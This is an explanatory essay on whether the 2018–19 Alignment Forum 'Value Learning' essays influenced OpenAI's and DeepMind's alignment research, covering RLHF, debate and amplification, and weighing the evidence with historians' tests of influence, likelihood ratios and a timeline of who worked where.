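# Personnel overlap between alignment essayists and lab safety teams, and how to judge claims of influence

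## The 2018 value learning essays and the lab teams of the time

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them want. In the late 2010s the field was small. Its researchers worked at universities, non-profit institutes and companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind, and many of them also wrote essays for public websites. AI companies have since worked extensively on ideas that those essays discussed, especially training systems on human feedback. Readers of the essays sometimes conclude that forum writing shaped what the labs did.

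In the autumn of 2018, a series of essays on "value learning", the problem of how a machine can find out what people want, began to appear on a new website, the AI Alignment Forum. Paul Christiano wrote two of them. He was by then a researcher at OpenAI, already working on the same problem. Filan (2021), introducing him on a podcast, says that he received a doctorate in 2017, then did alignment research at OpenAI and eventually ran its language model alignment team. If OpenAI's later work resembles Christiano's essays, the resemblance alone doesn't show whether the company took an idea from a forum or employed the person who already held it.

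### The forum and its opening series

*Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (Habryka, 2018) gave the launch date as 29 October 2018. The forum was built by the team behind LessWrong, an older discussion site where AI risk had long been a topic. It replaced a smaller site that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, had maintained for two years. Every forum post and comment also appeared automatically on LessWrong, where anybody could reply, and forum members could promote good LessWrong contributions to the forum.

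In *Introducing the AI Alignment Forum (FAQ)*, Habryka, Pace and colleagues put the forum's membership at only 50 to 100 people, drawn from OpenAI, DeepMind, MIRI and university centres such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. They were looking for a moderator from each of those four. They had also asked people with early access how often they wanted to see various kinds of post. The 34 who answered gave machine learning research of the OpenAI and DeepMind sort 4.2 out of 5, close behind the 4.4 for theory of the MIRI and CHAI sort. Lab researchers therefore belonged to the forum from the first day, and its members wanted lab research on it, so the forum was not a group of outsiders sending ideas into the companies.

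The forum opened with three series. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI wrote one on agents that are part of the world they reason about. Christiano, whom the FAQ lists as "of OpenAI", compiled another on a training scheme called iterated amplification. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at CHAI, wrote and compiled *Value Learning*.

Value learning means having an AI system infer what people want from their behaviour or feedback, instead of giving it a written objective. LessWrong's topic page on *Value Learning* traces the idea to a 2011 proposal by Daniel Dewey, in which an agent starts with many candidate utility functions (scores for how good outcomes are), assigns each a probability, and acts on the average. Besides a preface, Shah's series has eighteen essays, published between 1 November 2018 and 3 February 2019. Its three parts cover ambitious value learning, whether an advanced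 AI system needs a utility function, and narrow value learning.

### Why behaviour does not settle what people value

Ambitious value learning is the attempt to learn a full account of human values, good enough for an AI system to optimise without further correction. The standard tool would be inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from behaviour and infers the reward that would explain it, the reverse of training a system to earn a given reward.

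In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano argues that inferring what a person wants is unsolved even in the easiest version of the problem. Suppose a computer with unlimited power has a lookup table of everything a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must produce any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Predicting the person's behaviour perfectly doesn't solve this, because a machine that acts on those predictions will only imitate the person, mistakes included. To do better than the person, the machine needs a way to identify which actions were mistakes. Researchers usually improve a model by making it more accurate, but predicting behaviour more accurately doesn't separate the good part of a decision from the bad part.

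Armstrong argues in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* that a machine could not learn a person's values and mistakes together without further assumptions. He represents the person's values as a reward function R, and the way the person turns wants into actions as a planner p. An observer can establish only that p(R) = π, where π is the person's complete behaviour. Many pairs of planner and reward satisfy this equation. In one, the planner is perfectly rational and the reward is for doing exactly what the person does. In another, the signs of both are flipped, so the person wants the reverse and reliably fails to get it. In a third, the reward is zero everywhere and the planner produces the behaviour regardless.

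Preferring the simplest explanation does not pick out the sensible pair. Armstrong measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that generates a thing, and shows that the absurd pairs are either simpler than the sensible one or only a fixed amount more complex. Shah is more cautious in a note above the post. Because the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity, he treats it as suggestive for the methods that machine learning engineers use to favour simple models.

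A commenter on the post raised a different objection, asking why the need for assumptions should be alarming when obvious facts, such as that people generally avoid stabbing themselves, rule out many of the absurd reward functions. Armstrong agreed that a few such facts eliminate the post's examples, but denied that they leave only safe candidates. He added that he wanted to make inverse reinforcement learning work, not discard it. The theorem thus leaves the approach open, but the burden falls on whoever supplies the assumptions.

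Supplying them by hand risks what statisticians call mis-specification, where the true process lies outside the family of models under consideration. Steinhardt, in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, gives the example of fitting a straight line to a curve. The best line depends on which stretch of the curve the data came from, and more data from the same stretch will not make the line fit the rest. Steinhardt and Evans apply this to people. If someone walks to a café without knowing it has closed, a model that assumes they have full knowledge will infer that they like walking.

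Steinhardt and Evans use the example of Alice, a procrastinator who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last. They ran two inference models on her choices. One assumed near-optimal behaviour and, after six days, assigned a very high probability to Alice not caring about the task. The other allowed for the possibility that she gives too much weight to the present, and it never assigned that conclusion such a high probability. Both models had the same data, so the difference came from their assumptions about human error. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, 2025) summarises later formal work on this problem.

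Shah gave a more personal account in an interview with Perry (2018), *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah*. He had tried to learn people's biases with deep learning, assuming that people are often close to rational and plan alike on similar tasks. In simplified settings this could do better than assuming that people never err, though he rated the results as middling at best. He also doubted that even correctly inferred values would be safe to act on forever, because the values people hold now may lead to bizarre answers in a changed world, such as one where a voter can make a million copies of himself. He preferred to build systems that do what people want now and keep adjusting as people change.

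That preference explains the rest of the series. In part two Shah goes back to a common argument, that any sufficiently intelligent system must behave as if it maximised a utility function, so safety depends on getting the function right. He replies that every possible behaviour maximises some utility function, so the argument can't be used to predict which systems people will build. They may well build systems that pursue goals, but this isn't mathematically necessary.

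Part three covers narrow value learning, which means learning what people want in a particular task or setting. Shah (2019), in *What is narrow value learning?*, defines it by the domain: the system produces the desired behaviour there, and nobody expects it to handle novel circumstances. Christiano's second essay, also on Arbital as *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, defines it slightly differently. On his account, a narrow learner picks up a person's immediate subgoals, such as scheduling an appointment, while an ambitious one learns preferences over the very long term and could keep pursuing them after the person's death. Other essays in this part discuss learning social norms, the need for continuing human feedback, and systems that remain uncertain about their reward.

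### New essays and reprints

Much of part one had been published before. Shah aimed to collect the best public writing on ambitious value learning and tie it together, and each guest post in that part has a note from him linking to the earlier original.

| Contributor | Essays in the series | Status in 2018–19 |
|---|---|---|
| Rohin Shah | Thirteen, including all of part two, and the preface | New |
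| Paul Christiano | *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*; *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* | Reprints |
| Stuart Armstrong | *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* | Reprint |
| Jacob Steinhardt | *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* | Reprint |
| Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans | *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | Reprint |

The phrase "the 2018 essays" covers both reprints and new essays, which are different kinds of evidence. A lab researcher could have read any of the five reprints before the forum existed, so a claim that the series itself had an effect has to rest on Shah's new essays or on the new readers he found for the old ones.

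The series did have readers. Ten days after the last essay appeared, a reading group in Cambridge University's engineering department met to discuss part one. Garriga Alonso (2019), in *Ambitious Value Learning*, told the group that ambitious value learning was the "traditional" research agenda of AI safety and that Shah was challenging it. If other readers took the series the same way, its most likely effect was to put people off that approach, which would be harder to detect in a lab's publications than the adoption of a method.

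### What the labs were working on

OpenAI, founded in San Francisco in 2015, and DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought in 2014, both had safety teams by the time the forum opened. In 2017, researchers from both had published a paper, with Christiano as lead author, on training agents from people's choices between pairs of short video clips. During 2018, OpenAI's team published proposals for debate and iterated amplification. DeepMind's team published a research plan around reward models in November, when most of part one appeared. Ideas from the labs also reached the forum. In his opening essay, Shah explained his target using DeepMind's distinction between the ideal specification, which is what people really want, and the design specification, which is what engineers actually give a system. The Future of Life Institute's *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah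 (Part 1)* treats OpenAI, DeepMind, CHAI and MIRI as neighbouring schools within one field and includes the forum's opening series in its reading list.

In the labs' vocabulary, intent alignment is the aim that an AI system tries to do what its operator wants. If an AI system planning a family's holiday books a beach hotel because it wrongly believes the family likes beaches, it is still aligned by Christiano's definition, since it is only mistaken about what they want. Other writers on the forum used "alignment" more broadly, to include finding out which values are right, so two documents can use the word to mean different things.

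Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, means training a model against a reward learned from human judgements of its behaviour. The family repeatedly compares two itineraries and picks the better one. Engineers train a reward model on these choices to score behaviour, then use its scores to train the planner towards the sort of itinerary the family picks. The reward model can score itineraries that nobody has looked at. If the family tends to choose whichever plan has the prettier photographs, the reward model will learn that too. RLHF therefore faces the difficulty at the centre of Shah's series, because treating a choice as evidence of what someone wants already assumes something about how people err.

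Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI systems on tasks too hard for people to judge unaided. The family can judge a plan for a weekend in Wales, but would struggle to judge one for a three-month journey through twelve countries with visas, vaccinations and two hundred bookings. Its preference between two plans for the longer trip is poor evidence of which would work.

Iterated amplification alternates between making an overseer stronger with AI help and training a model to match the result. For example, a family with an AI travel planner splits a question about its trip into smaller ones, such as whether the ferry runs in March and whether the visas overlap. The family asks copies of the planner about each and combines the answers into a better verdict than it could have reached alone. Engineers then train a new planner to reach that verdict directly, and the family uses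 the new planner in the next round.

In debate, two AI systems argue and a human judges which was more truthful and useful. For example, one system might defend a family's itinerary of two hundred bookings, while its opponent points out that forty minutes is too short to change planes in Istanbul. The family then only has to check that connection. Debate helps only if false claims are harder to defend than true ones, which was a conjecture when OpenAI's researchers proposed the method.

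### Three explanations of the resemblance

The essays and the lab programmes both treat written objectives as unreliable and look to continuing human judgement for a remedy. One explanation is transmission, meaning that lab researchers took up an idea from essays by other people. This would be the case if, for example, a DeepMind researcher had read Armstrong's theorem and redesigned an experiment because of it.

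The continuity explanation is that the same people carried one line of work from essays into a lab. Christiano is the obvious candidate. His essays and his lab research may both have come from the same thinking, and it would be odd to say that either influenced the other as a stranger's work might.

Convergence means that different people reached similar ideas from shared problems or earlier literature. Anyone who tries to train a machine on a task without an obvious score has to ask what people want from it, and the research on inverse reinforcement learning that Steinhardt and Evans cite goes back to 2000. A single lab programme can also draw on several sources. Christiano might have brought amplification to OpenAI himself, while one colleague learned about mis-specified models from Steinhardt's post and another arrived at reward models from the older literature without reading the forum.

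## What a claim of influence has to show

The claim "the forum influenced the labs" fits almost any history of the two. It would be true if one OpenAI engineer had picked up a phrase, or if DeepMind had rebuilt its safety team around Shah's essays. Evidence can count against the claim only once someone specifies which text influenced whom, which decision changed, and when.

Suppose someone claimed that Shah's *What is narrow value learning?* led DeepMind's safety team to build its research plan around reward models. The claim specifies a text, a recipient and a decision, but the dates refute it, because the plan came out in November 2018 and the essay in 2019. A defender could answer that Shah had shown people a draft, or that the team had read Christiano's older essay on the same distinction. Either might be true, but each is a new claim, with a different date or text, and needs its own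 evidence.

People who claim that an essay influenced a lab tend not to show that it changed a decision. A lab researcher may read an essay, admire it, recommend it to colleagues and then run the experiment she had already planned.

### What an essay can change

Most readers probably take "influence" to mean that a lab researcher first met an idea in an essay. This is hard to establish for the value learning series because of the older research and the reprints.

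An essay can also supply words, which spread more easily than ideas, so a shared word is poor evidence that an idea spread with it. Quentin Skinner, a historian of political thought, gave an example in *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas* (1969). The medieval writer Marsilius of Padua contrasted a ruler's executive role with the people's legislative role, and modern commentators argued over whether he had a doctrine of the separation of powers. But Marsilius was drawing on Aristotle, and the later doctrine grew out of a debate about Rome that began some two centuries after his death. The word "alignment", which forum writers and lab researchers both use, is no better as evidence. If a lab renames an existing project after reading a post, the post has influenced only the project's name.

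Influence on what a lab chooses to work on may leave no published evidence. If Shah's series discouraged a lab researcher from working on ambitious value learning, the researcher would have no paper on the topic in which to cite Shah.

Essays can also influence a lab by affecting who works there. A student might read the series, apply to a lab and spend three years there on something unrelated to value learning. Or a lab might hire an essayist because its managers liked the essays, even if nobody there took an idea from them. The evidence for this kind of influence is in applications, interviews and people's accounts of their own careers, so a search of research papers will miss it.

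### Skinner's conditions

Historians of political thought have argued about influence since the 1960s. Older histories traced a line of descent in which Machiavelli influenced Hobbes, Hobbes influenced or provoked Locke, Locke influenced Bolingbroke, and Edmund Burke wrote to counter Bolingbroke. Skinner compared such accounts to the genealogies that open the First Book of Chronicles.

In 1969 he set conditions for explaining a doctrine in a later writer, B, by the influence of an earlier one, A. Hyrkkänen (1983), in *Vaikuteanalyysi ja sen vaihtoehdot aatehistoriallisessa tutkimuksessa*, a Finnish article on the tracing of influences, restates them:

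- The doctrines of A and B are genuinely similar.
- B did not get the doctrine from anyone other than A.
- The similarity is not a matter of chance, which means ruling out that B reached the doctrine independently.

Skinner later made the conditions stricter in a revised version of the essay, which appeared in Arabic as *المعنى والفهم في تاريخ الأفكار*. The historian now needs evidence that B studied A's works. B must also have been unable to find the doctrine in any other writer or arrive at it alone.

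In Skinner's examples, Hobbes never explicitly discusses Machiavelli, and Locke never explicitly discusses Hobbes, so it is doubtful that either pair meets even the requirement that the later writer studied the earlier one. Locke could have found the supposedly Hobbesian doctrines in political writings of the 1650s. He certainly read some of these, but nobody knows how closely he read Hobbes. Burke could have found Bolingbroke's doctrines in many early eighteenth-century pamphlets against Robert Walpole's government. Skinner thinks independent discovery can't be ruled out in any of these cases, and he doubts that it could be in any other.

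Asking the people concerned would not solve this problem. Skinner argued in *The Limits of Historical Explanations* (1966) that a thinker who names an illustrious predecessor has shown only that he claims the debt. He may have picked up the predecessor's views second-hand and cited the more fashionable name, or he may be hiding a duller source.

Skinner also thought that more evidence would not help. A historian can show that Locke owned Hobbes's books and talked about them, and a sceptic can still call the resemblance a coincidence. If every idea in Locke also appeared in Hobbes in identical words, the sceptic would give in, but the historian would have proved copying, and "influence" was supposed to mean something looser. This argument has little force for the labs, because if a DeepMind paper reproduced a page of Armstrong's post, that would settle the question of transmission, whatever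 a historian called it.

Skinner also argues that a writer may take up a chance remark, or a misunderstanding of one, so any influence need not lie in the similarities between two people's main doctrines. And a historian who retreats from specific doctrines to a shared outlook or "ambience" can no longer single out a source, because many other writers will share that outlook. He argues that such a claim means only that one author reminds the historian of another. The same objection can be made to the claim that "the forum shaped how people at the labs think."

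### If hardly any case passes

One objection to these tests is that nearly every case fails them, so they can't separate good claims from bad ones. Hyrkkänen accepts the failure rate but treats it as a reason to reject the whole practice of claiming influence. His example is Eduard Bernstein, a German Marxist who moved to London in 1888 and began attending lectures at the Fabian Society, whose members hoped to reach socialism by reform. By the late 1890s Bernstein held much the same view. Historians concluded that the Fabians had converted him, because the two positions were alike, the Fabians had reached theirs first and Bernstein knew them.

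All three observations were correct, but Hyrkkänen thinks the conclusion doesn't follow. One of the historians who drew it, Bo Gustafsson, had shown that plenty of other reformers held such views before Bernstein did. Another, Herbert Frei, accepted that Bernstein might have changed his mind without meeting a Fabian, but still went on to measure how much the Fabians had influenced him. Bernstein denied that they had. His historians replied that he denied it too eagerly and too often to be convincing, or that admitting it would have ruined him politically in Germany. They did not count his denial as evidence against their theory, though an admission would have supported it.

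The usual argument that the forums influenced the labs also rests on three facts: the ideas are similar, the forums had them first, and the two groups were in contact. Hyrkkänen would rather treat ideas as answers to questions and ask which problems Bernstein and the Fabians shared. Applied to the labs, this means assuming that both groups reached similar ideas independently because they faced the same problems, unless there is evidence that the ideas passed from the forums to the labs.

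Other historians think the scepticism goes too far. In a note to "Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas", Skinner cites Francis Oakley, a historian of the medieval Church, who argues that Skinner's argument is over-sceptical and weak. Skinner adds that he doesn't deny that historians can use the concept of influence fruitfully, and that he has sometimes used it himself. He wants each use to pass the tests.

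Specialists do sometimes regard an influence as established, as Oakley's own research shows. He studied conciliar theory, the medieval doctrine that a general council of the Church has authority over the pope. In *Voluntarism and Conciliarism in the Work of Francis Oakley*, Fasolt accepts that this theory had a lasting influence on early modern political thought. He considers the route from the Council of Constance, in the early fifteenth century, to the English revolution of 1688 securely mapped, largely thanks to Oakley. It probably helps that this influence concerns a tradition carried on by many people, which is easier to trace than one writer's debt to another.

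Another objection is that talk of influence makes the recipient sound passive. Browning (2010), in *Agency and Influence in the History of Political Thought*, attributes this objection to Conal Condren and draws on the philosophers Mark Bevir and R. G. Collingwood to answer the critics. Hyrkkänen similarly argues that even a proven influence would not explain why Bernstein adopted these ideas when he had met so many others. A defender of influence can accept this. Anyone who claims that an essay influenced a lab researcher must name the decision that changed and also explain why she, with her own problems and much else to read, found this essay worth acting on.

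The sceptics are right that the conditions can't prove influence, but the conditions are still a good guide to where a claim is weak. For example, if a historian finds Hobbes's doctrine in a pamphlet from the 1650s, Locke may have got it from the pamphlet rather than from Hobbes.

### When the writer and the recipient are the same person

Skinner's conditions presuppose that A and B are different people, so they don't work when Christiano is both. He has certainly studied his own essays, and his research at OpenAI does resemble them, but he obviously didn't need to read them to arrive at their ideas. Likeness, priority and contact would all be present even if nobody at OpenAI had ever read the forum.

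The order of publication is also weaker evidence of influence than usual when the essayist worked on the paper. He may publish thinking he did for the paper a year before it appears, or explain why he wrote it only after it is out.

Overlap also makes it harder to judge whether an essay influenced Christiano's colleagues. Someone at OpenAI who learned about amplification from Christiano over lunch was influenced by him but not by the essay. Years later, an outsider comparing her papers with the essay couldn't tell whether she had read it.

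The forum could still have influenced the lab through him. If a commenter found a flaw in one of his posts and he changed his mind, he would have carried the correction into the lab. To show this, a historian would need the comment, a later revision made in response to it and a matching change in the lab's work.

The explanations lead to different expectations about what a reader should find:

| Evidence | If transmission | If continuity | If convergence |
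|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | People with no tie to the essayist cite the essay where they explain a design choice | The essayist cites his own earlier essays, or sees no need to | Papers cite older literature in common and seldom cite the essay |
| Dates | The lab changes course after the essay, or a draft of it, becomes available | The work starts when the person arrives, and essays and papers may come in either order | Similar work starts in unconnected places, sometimes before the essay |
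| Vocabulary | Strangers use the essay's peculiar terms, examples and mistakes | The same person's terms change together in essays and papers | Different groups have different names for much the same thing |
| A key person leaves | The work goes on, because colleagues hold the idea themselves | The work slows, stops or moves with the person | The work goes on, there and elsewhere |

Shared mistakes are particularly useful evidence. Two groups may both find a correct argument because it is correct, but they are unlikely to invent the same odd error. Departures are harder to interpret. A line of work may continue after the person who brought it leaves because that person taught colleagues well or because the company depends on it for a product, and it may stop for lack of money. Since the work should continue under both transmission and convergence, a departure mainly tests whether it can continue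 without that person.

### How much one citation is worth

Skinner concluded that the historian is stuck with "the language of betting and guessing". But some bets are better than others, and the likelihood ratio is a standard way to work out how far a piece of evidence should shift a bet. It is the probability of finding the evidence if one explanation is true, divided by the probability of finding it if a rival is true. Multiplying the odds before seeing the evidence by this ratio gives the odds afterwards.

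The following calculations are illustrations, and all the numbers in them are assumed.

Suppose a lab paper cites a forum essay. If the lab's researchers took the idea from the essay (transmission), the probability of a citation might be 0.8. If the essayist joined the lab and helped write the paper (continuity), it might also be 0.8, since researchers routinely cite their own earlier work. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.8 = 1, so neither this citation nor fifty more of the same kind would change a reader's odds of transmission against continuity.

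Now suppose that nobody on the paper wrote the essay or worked with its author, and that the citation appears in the paper's explanation of why the design changed. If the probability of such a citation is 0.8 under transmission and 0.1 under continuity, the ratio is 8. A reader who began at even odds should now be at 8 to 1, a probability of about 89 per cent. One who began at 1 to 10 should now be at 8 to 10, or about 44 per cent, and may reasonably remain unconvinced.

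The absence of a citation is also evidence. On the same assumptions, the probability of not finding one is 0.2 under transmission and 0.9 under continuity, which favours continuity by 4.5 to 1. Bernstein's historians did not count absence as evidence in this way. But if finding a piece of evidence would support a claim, failing to find it after a proper search must weaken the claim at least a little.

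A likelihood ratio compares only two explanations, so the citation that favoured transmission over continuity by 8 to 1 may favour it less strongly over convergence. Researchers who reached an idea independently might find the essay later and cite it out of courtesy. If the probability of that is 0.3, the citation favours transmission over convergence by less than 3 to 1.

In these terms, Skinner requires evidence that would be impossible under every rival explanation, since he demands that B had no other source and could not have reached the doctrine alone. A likelihood ratio requires only that the evidence be improbable under those explanations, and historical evidence can sometimes meet that standard. The method's weakness is that someone has to choose the probabilities, and a person who badly wants the forum to have mattered will choose ones that favor influence. Writing them down at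 least lets other people object to a particular number.

### How many labs count as separate cases

A reader may also hear that several labs took up the same idea, as if each were a fresh piece of evidence. Whether it is depends on how closely the labs are connected. If n cases each have a correlation of r with every other, their effective number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If n measurements are independent and each has variance v, their average has variance v/n. If every pair instead has correlation r, the average has variance (v/n)(1 + (n − 1)r). The effective number is how many independent measurements would give an average with that same variance. Survey statisticians make the same correction when they interview many pupils from one school.

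Four labs that hire from one another, read the same papers and have had some of the same people on their safety teams might have r = 0.75. The effective number is then 4/(1 + 3 × 0.75) = 4/3.25, or about 1.2, so the four labs provide hardly more evidence than one.

The correction matters most when someone combines likelihood ratios. Four independent findings, each with a ratio of 8, would have a combined ratio of 4,096. With an effective number of 1.2 findings, the combined ratio is very roughly 13.

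Nobody can measure r for a handful of AI labs, and using a single value for every pair is a simplification. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, for example, so it is closer to OpenAI than to a university group. The effective number is sensitive to r: the same four labs would count as about 2.3 at r = 0.25, but as 1.23 at r = 0.75. At the higher value, adding a fifth lab raises the effective number only to 1.25, so a reader would learn more by finding out who had worked where than by adding another lab.

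## Who wrote what, when, and where they worked

To test a claim about the value learning essays, a reader needs a table of texts with the date each one first became public, its authors, and where each author worked when writing it. A table of people is not enough, because most of them have changed jobs at least once.

### Dating a text and placing its author

Essays should be dated by their first publication. Christiano's essay on the easy goal inference problem exists in at least three places. He published it on his own blog in 2015. Arbital's *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* is an undated copy, filed under the name of that blog. The forum's November 2018 reprint links to the original but doesn't give its date. Using the reprint's date would place the essay three years too late, after Christiano had joined OpenAI.

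A reprint without its original date may still contain clues to when it was written. Steinhardt and Evans compare human drivers of the 1930s with a self-driving car in 2016, and they use voters who switch between Trump and Clinton to illustrate a point about polling. They published the post in early 2017, more than a year before the forum opened.

Authors can revise a paper without changing its original date. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) first proposed debate in May 2018, but the current version cites a paper from that October. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), a formal paper on Armstrong's theorem, dates from December 2017, but the current version cites work from 2018 and 2019. If a claim of influence depends on one passage, somebody has to check that the passage was in the first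 version.

The employer to record is the one printed on the text or confirmed by a source from the same year. Some papers need two entries for one author. Sören Mindermann's address on the paper with Armstrong is in Toronto, but a footnote places the work at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford. David Krueger, who co-wrote DeepMind's 2018 research plan, belonged to Mila, an institute in Montreal, and did the work as an intern at DeepMind. The 2017 paper on human feedback lists its co-author Tom Brown with a private email address and no employer. Brown later co-founded Anthropic, but that doesn't show where Brown worked in 2017.

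Profiles are a poor source for old affiliations because people update them. In November 2026, Shah's forum profile placed him on DeepMind's technical AGI safety team, but he was not there when he wrote the series. CHAI's *Rohin Shah Leads Q&A on the Value Learning Sequence* (2019) describes him still discussing his work at CHAI that May, and the introduction to a later talk of his describes him as a sixth-year doctoral student there. He had begun his doctorate in program synthesis and moved to CHAI at the start of his fourth year.

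### Seven careers

| Person | Text and first publication | Where they worked then | Later posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Two series essays, 2015 | Doctoral student at Berkeley | OpenAI, 2017 to early 2021; Alignment Research Center, 2021; US AI Safety Institute, 2024 |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Two series essays (one with Evans), early 2017 | Doctoral student at Stanford | Berkeley faculty, 2019; co-founded Transluce, a non-profit, 2024 |
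| Owain Evans | One series essay, early 2017 | FHI, Oxford | Founded Truthful AI, a non-profit in Berkeley |
| Stuart Armstrong | One series essay, 2017 | FHI, with a second affiliation at MIRI | Co-founded Aligned AI, a company in Oxford, 2022 |
| Rohin Shah | Thirteen series essays and the preface, 2018–19 | Doctoral student at CHAI, Berkeley | DeepMind, from 2020 |
| Jan Leike | No series essay; lab papers in 2017 and 2018 | DeepMind | OpenAI, 2021; Anthropic, 2024 |
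| Geoffrey Irving | No series essay; debate paper, 2018 | OpenAI | DeepMind, 2019; UK AI Security Institute, 2024 |

The last column gives the year each person took up their post, and they may have moved since. According to his profile, Shah was in his post in late 2026. A 2023 profile calling Leike the head of alignment at OpenAI would have been out of date by the summer of 2024.

None of the five essayists was on staff at OpenAI or DeepMind when they first published their contributions. Leike and Irving were on staff then but wrote nothing for the series.

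### How RLHF came to OpenAI

Christiano gave his own history of the RLHF work in 2023, while defending it against people who thought it had done more harm than good. He first posted on the subject in 2015, and already believed that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people, perhaps with AI help, rate its actions by their likely consequences, and then train it to take the actions they rated highly. He expected simple versions to run into trouble because consequences are hard to judge. But before 2017 most of the machine learning researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they weren't interested in the deeper difficulties.

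Paul Christiano started full-time at OpenAI in 2017 and took up learning from human feedback as a project. He considered generating the feedback with a program, which would have been enough to show that a system could learn from a practical amount of it. His manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that real people would make a more compelling demonstration. Christiano, Leike and colleagues published the result in June 2017 as *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*.

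Contractors chose between clips, one or two seconds long, of an agent playing an Atari game or moving a simulated robot. They usually answered within three to five seconds. If the reward model's predicted rewards add up to R₁ over the first clip and R₂ over the second, the probability that a person prefers the first is

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

Totals of 3 and 2, for example, give a probability of about 73 per cent. The researchers also assumed that a person answers at random one time in ten, which lowers this figure to about 71 per cent and limits any such probability to 95 per cent. The agent learned most of the tasks with feedback on less than 1 per cent of its interactions. It learned a backflip, a movement for which it is hard to write a reward by hand, with about an hour of human time.

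The formula treats people as choosing at random with a bias towards the better option. In his 2015 essay, Christiano listed this assumption among the very simple error models then in use and objected that people are not rational agents with some noise on top. Two years later he led a paper whose system relied on it. This was consistent with the essay, where he also accepted that a simple error model is good enough in a narrow domain, and a backflip is a very narrow one. Still, the essay's main argument did not determine the paper's design, so an essayist's name on a lab paper doesn't show which of his ideas went into it.

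Christiano wanted to move on to language models. In mid-2017 his colleague Alec Radford helped him build a prototype, but it didn't look promising enough to scale up. Irving joined at about the same time. He wanted to start with RLHF and then go beyond it with debate, and he was more convinced than Christiano that this work should use language models. In 2018 Irving started a larger team, which finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019.

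When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team. It published a follow-up paper on summarising text, and Christiano thought the method was close to ready for use in products. Some of the team's members began applying it to products, and Ryan Lowe eventually led that effort, which became a separate team. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to return to theory, and Leike replaced him.

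The first part of this history is probably as clear a case of continuity as there is. Christiano had the idea, wrote about it, then joined a lab and built it there.

Of the three people who led the team, only Christiano contributed to the value learning series. Irving was already enthusiastic about RLHF when he arrived, and he might have learned of it from the posts, the 2017 paper or conversation. Leike had co-written the 2017 paper at DeepMind, so he had known the method for more than three years when he took over. The work also continued after Irving and Christiano left. Christiano's move therefore explains how RLHF got to OpenAI, but by 2021 the work there no longer depended on him.

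This account is one participant's memory, written down years later to justify what he had done. He doesn't flatter himself much, though. He credits Amodei with the decision to use real people, and admits that his timetables for the language model work were about two and a half times too optimistic. Other sources also support the main dates. The papers' headings list him at OpenAI in 2017 and Irving there in 2018, and Filan mentioned in 2021 that Christiano had run the language model alignment team. Nobody has confirmed the private conversations in the same way.

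### Debate, across three employers

Irving's research is a second case of continuity. In the 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues explain how debate could settle a dispute about a computation far too long for a judge to follow. One debater states the result after all the steps and after half of them. The other picks the half that contains the error. They repeat this on shorter and shorter stretches until they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. According to a footnote, the method works only for deterministic computations, which give the same result every time.

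Five years later Irving was at Google DeepMind and still working on that limitation. The original scheme assumed that the honest debater could simulate an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduced new forms of debate in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number, which grows far more slowly as the problem gets longer. These new forms also cover systems with random behaviour.

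Irving then moved to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and continued the research there. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which he wrote with Buhl, Pfau and a fourth author in 2025, argues that debate could help show that an AI system is safe. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) develops the theory further. One person's work on the same technical problem at three employers is better evidence of continuity than a general likeness between essays and papers.

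Irving also published a post about debate on the Alignment Forum with Simon Marshall, but it came out in 2025, seven years after the original paper. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a study supported by the Australian government, cites both the paper and the post. Someone who knew only the post and the 2026 study might think this line of research began on the forum.

### The series and the lab papers in order

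| Date | Text |
|---|---|
| 2015 | Christiano's two essays, on his blog |
| Early 2017 | Steinhardt's post, then his post with Evans |
| June 2017 | RLHF paper, OpenAI and DeepMind |
| December 2017 | Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, following Armstrong's post |
| May 2018 | Debate paper, OpenAI |
| October 2018 | Amplification paper, OpenAI |
| 1–11 November 2018 | Part one of the series |
| 19 November 2018 | Reward modeling agenda, DeepMind |
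| 3 February 2019 | Conclusion of the series |

The series cannot have inspired the RLHF paper or the debate paper, since both came out before it began, the RLHF paper by more than a year. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), the amplification paper, also came out before the first essay, though only by a couple of weeks. Christiano co-wrote all three papers, so the ideas may well go back to his earlier writing.

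DeepMind's agenda is a less clear case. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed extending reward models to tasks too complex for the user to judge through recursive reward modeling, in which agents trained with reward models help people evaluate the next agent. Part one of the series, which opened with *What is ambitious value learning?*, finished eight days before the paper was published, so a DeepMind researcher could have read all of it first.

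It is very unlikely to have made much difference to the agenda. Shah (2018), in *Alignment Newsletter #31*, told his readers about the new forum on 5 November, so anyone who learned of it there had two weeks before the agenda came out. The agenda is a long document that thanks 38 people for detailed feedback, which would have taken more than two weeks to gather. At most, part one could have prompted some late changes, since parts two and three had not started to appear.

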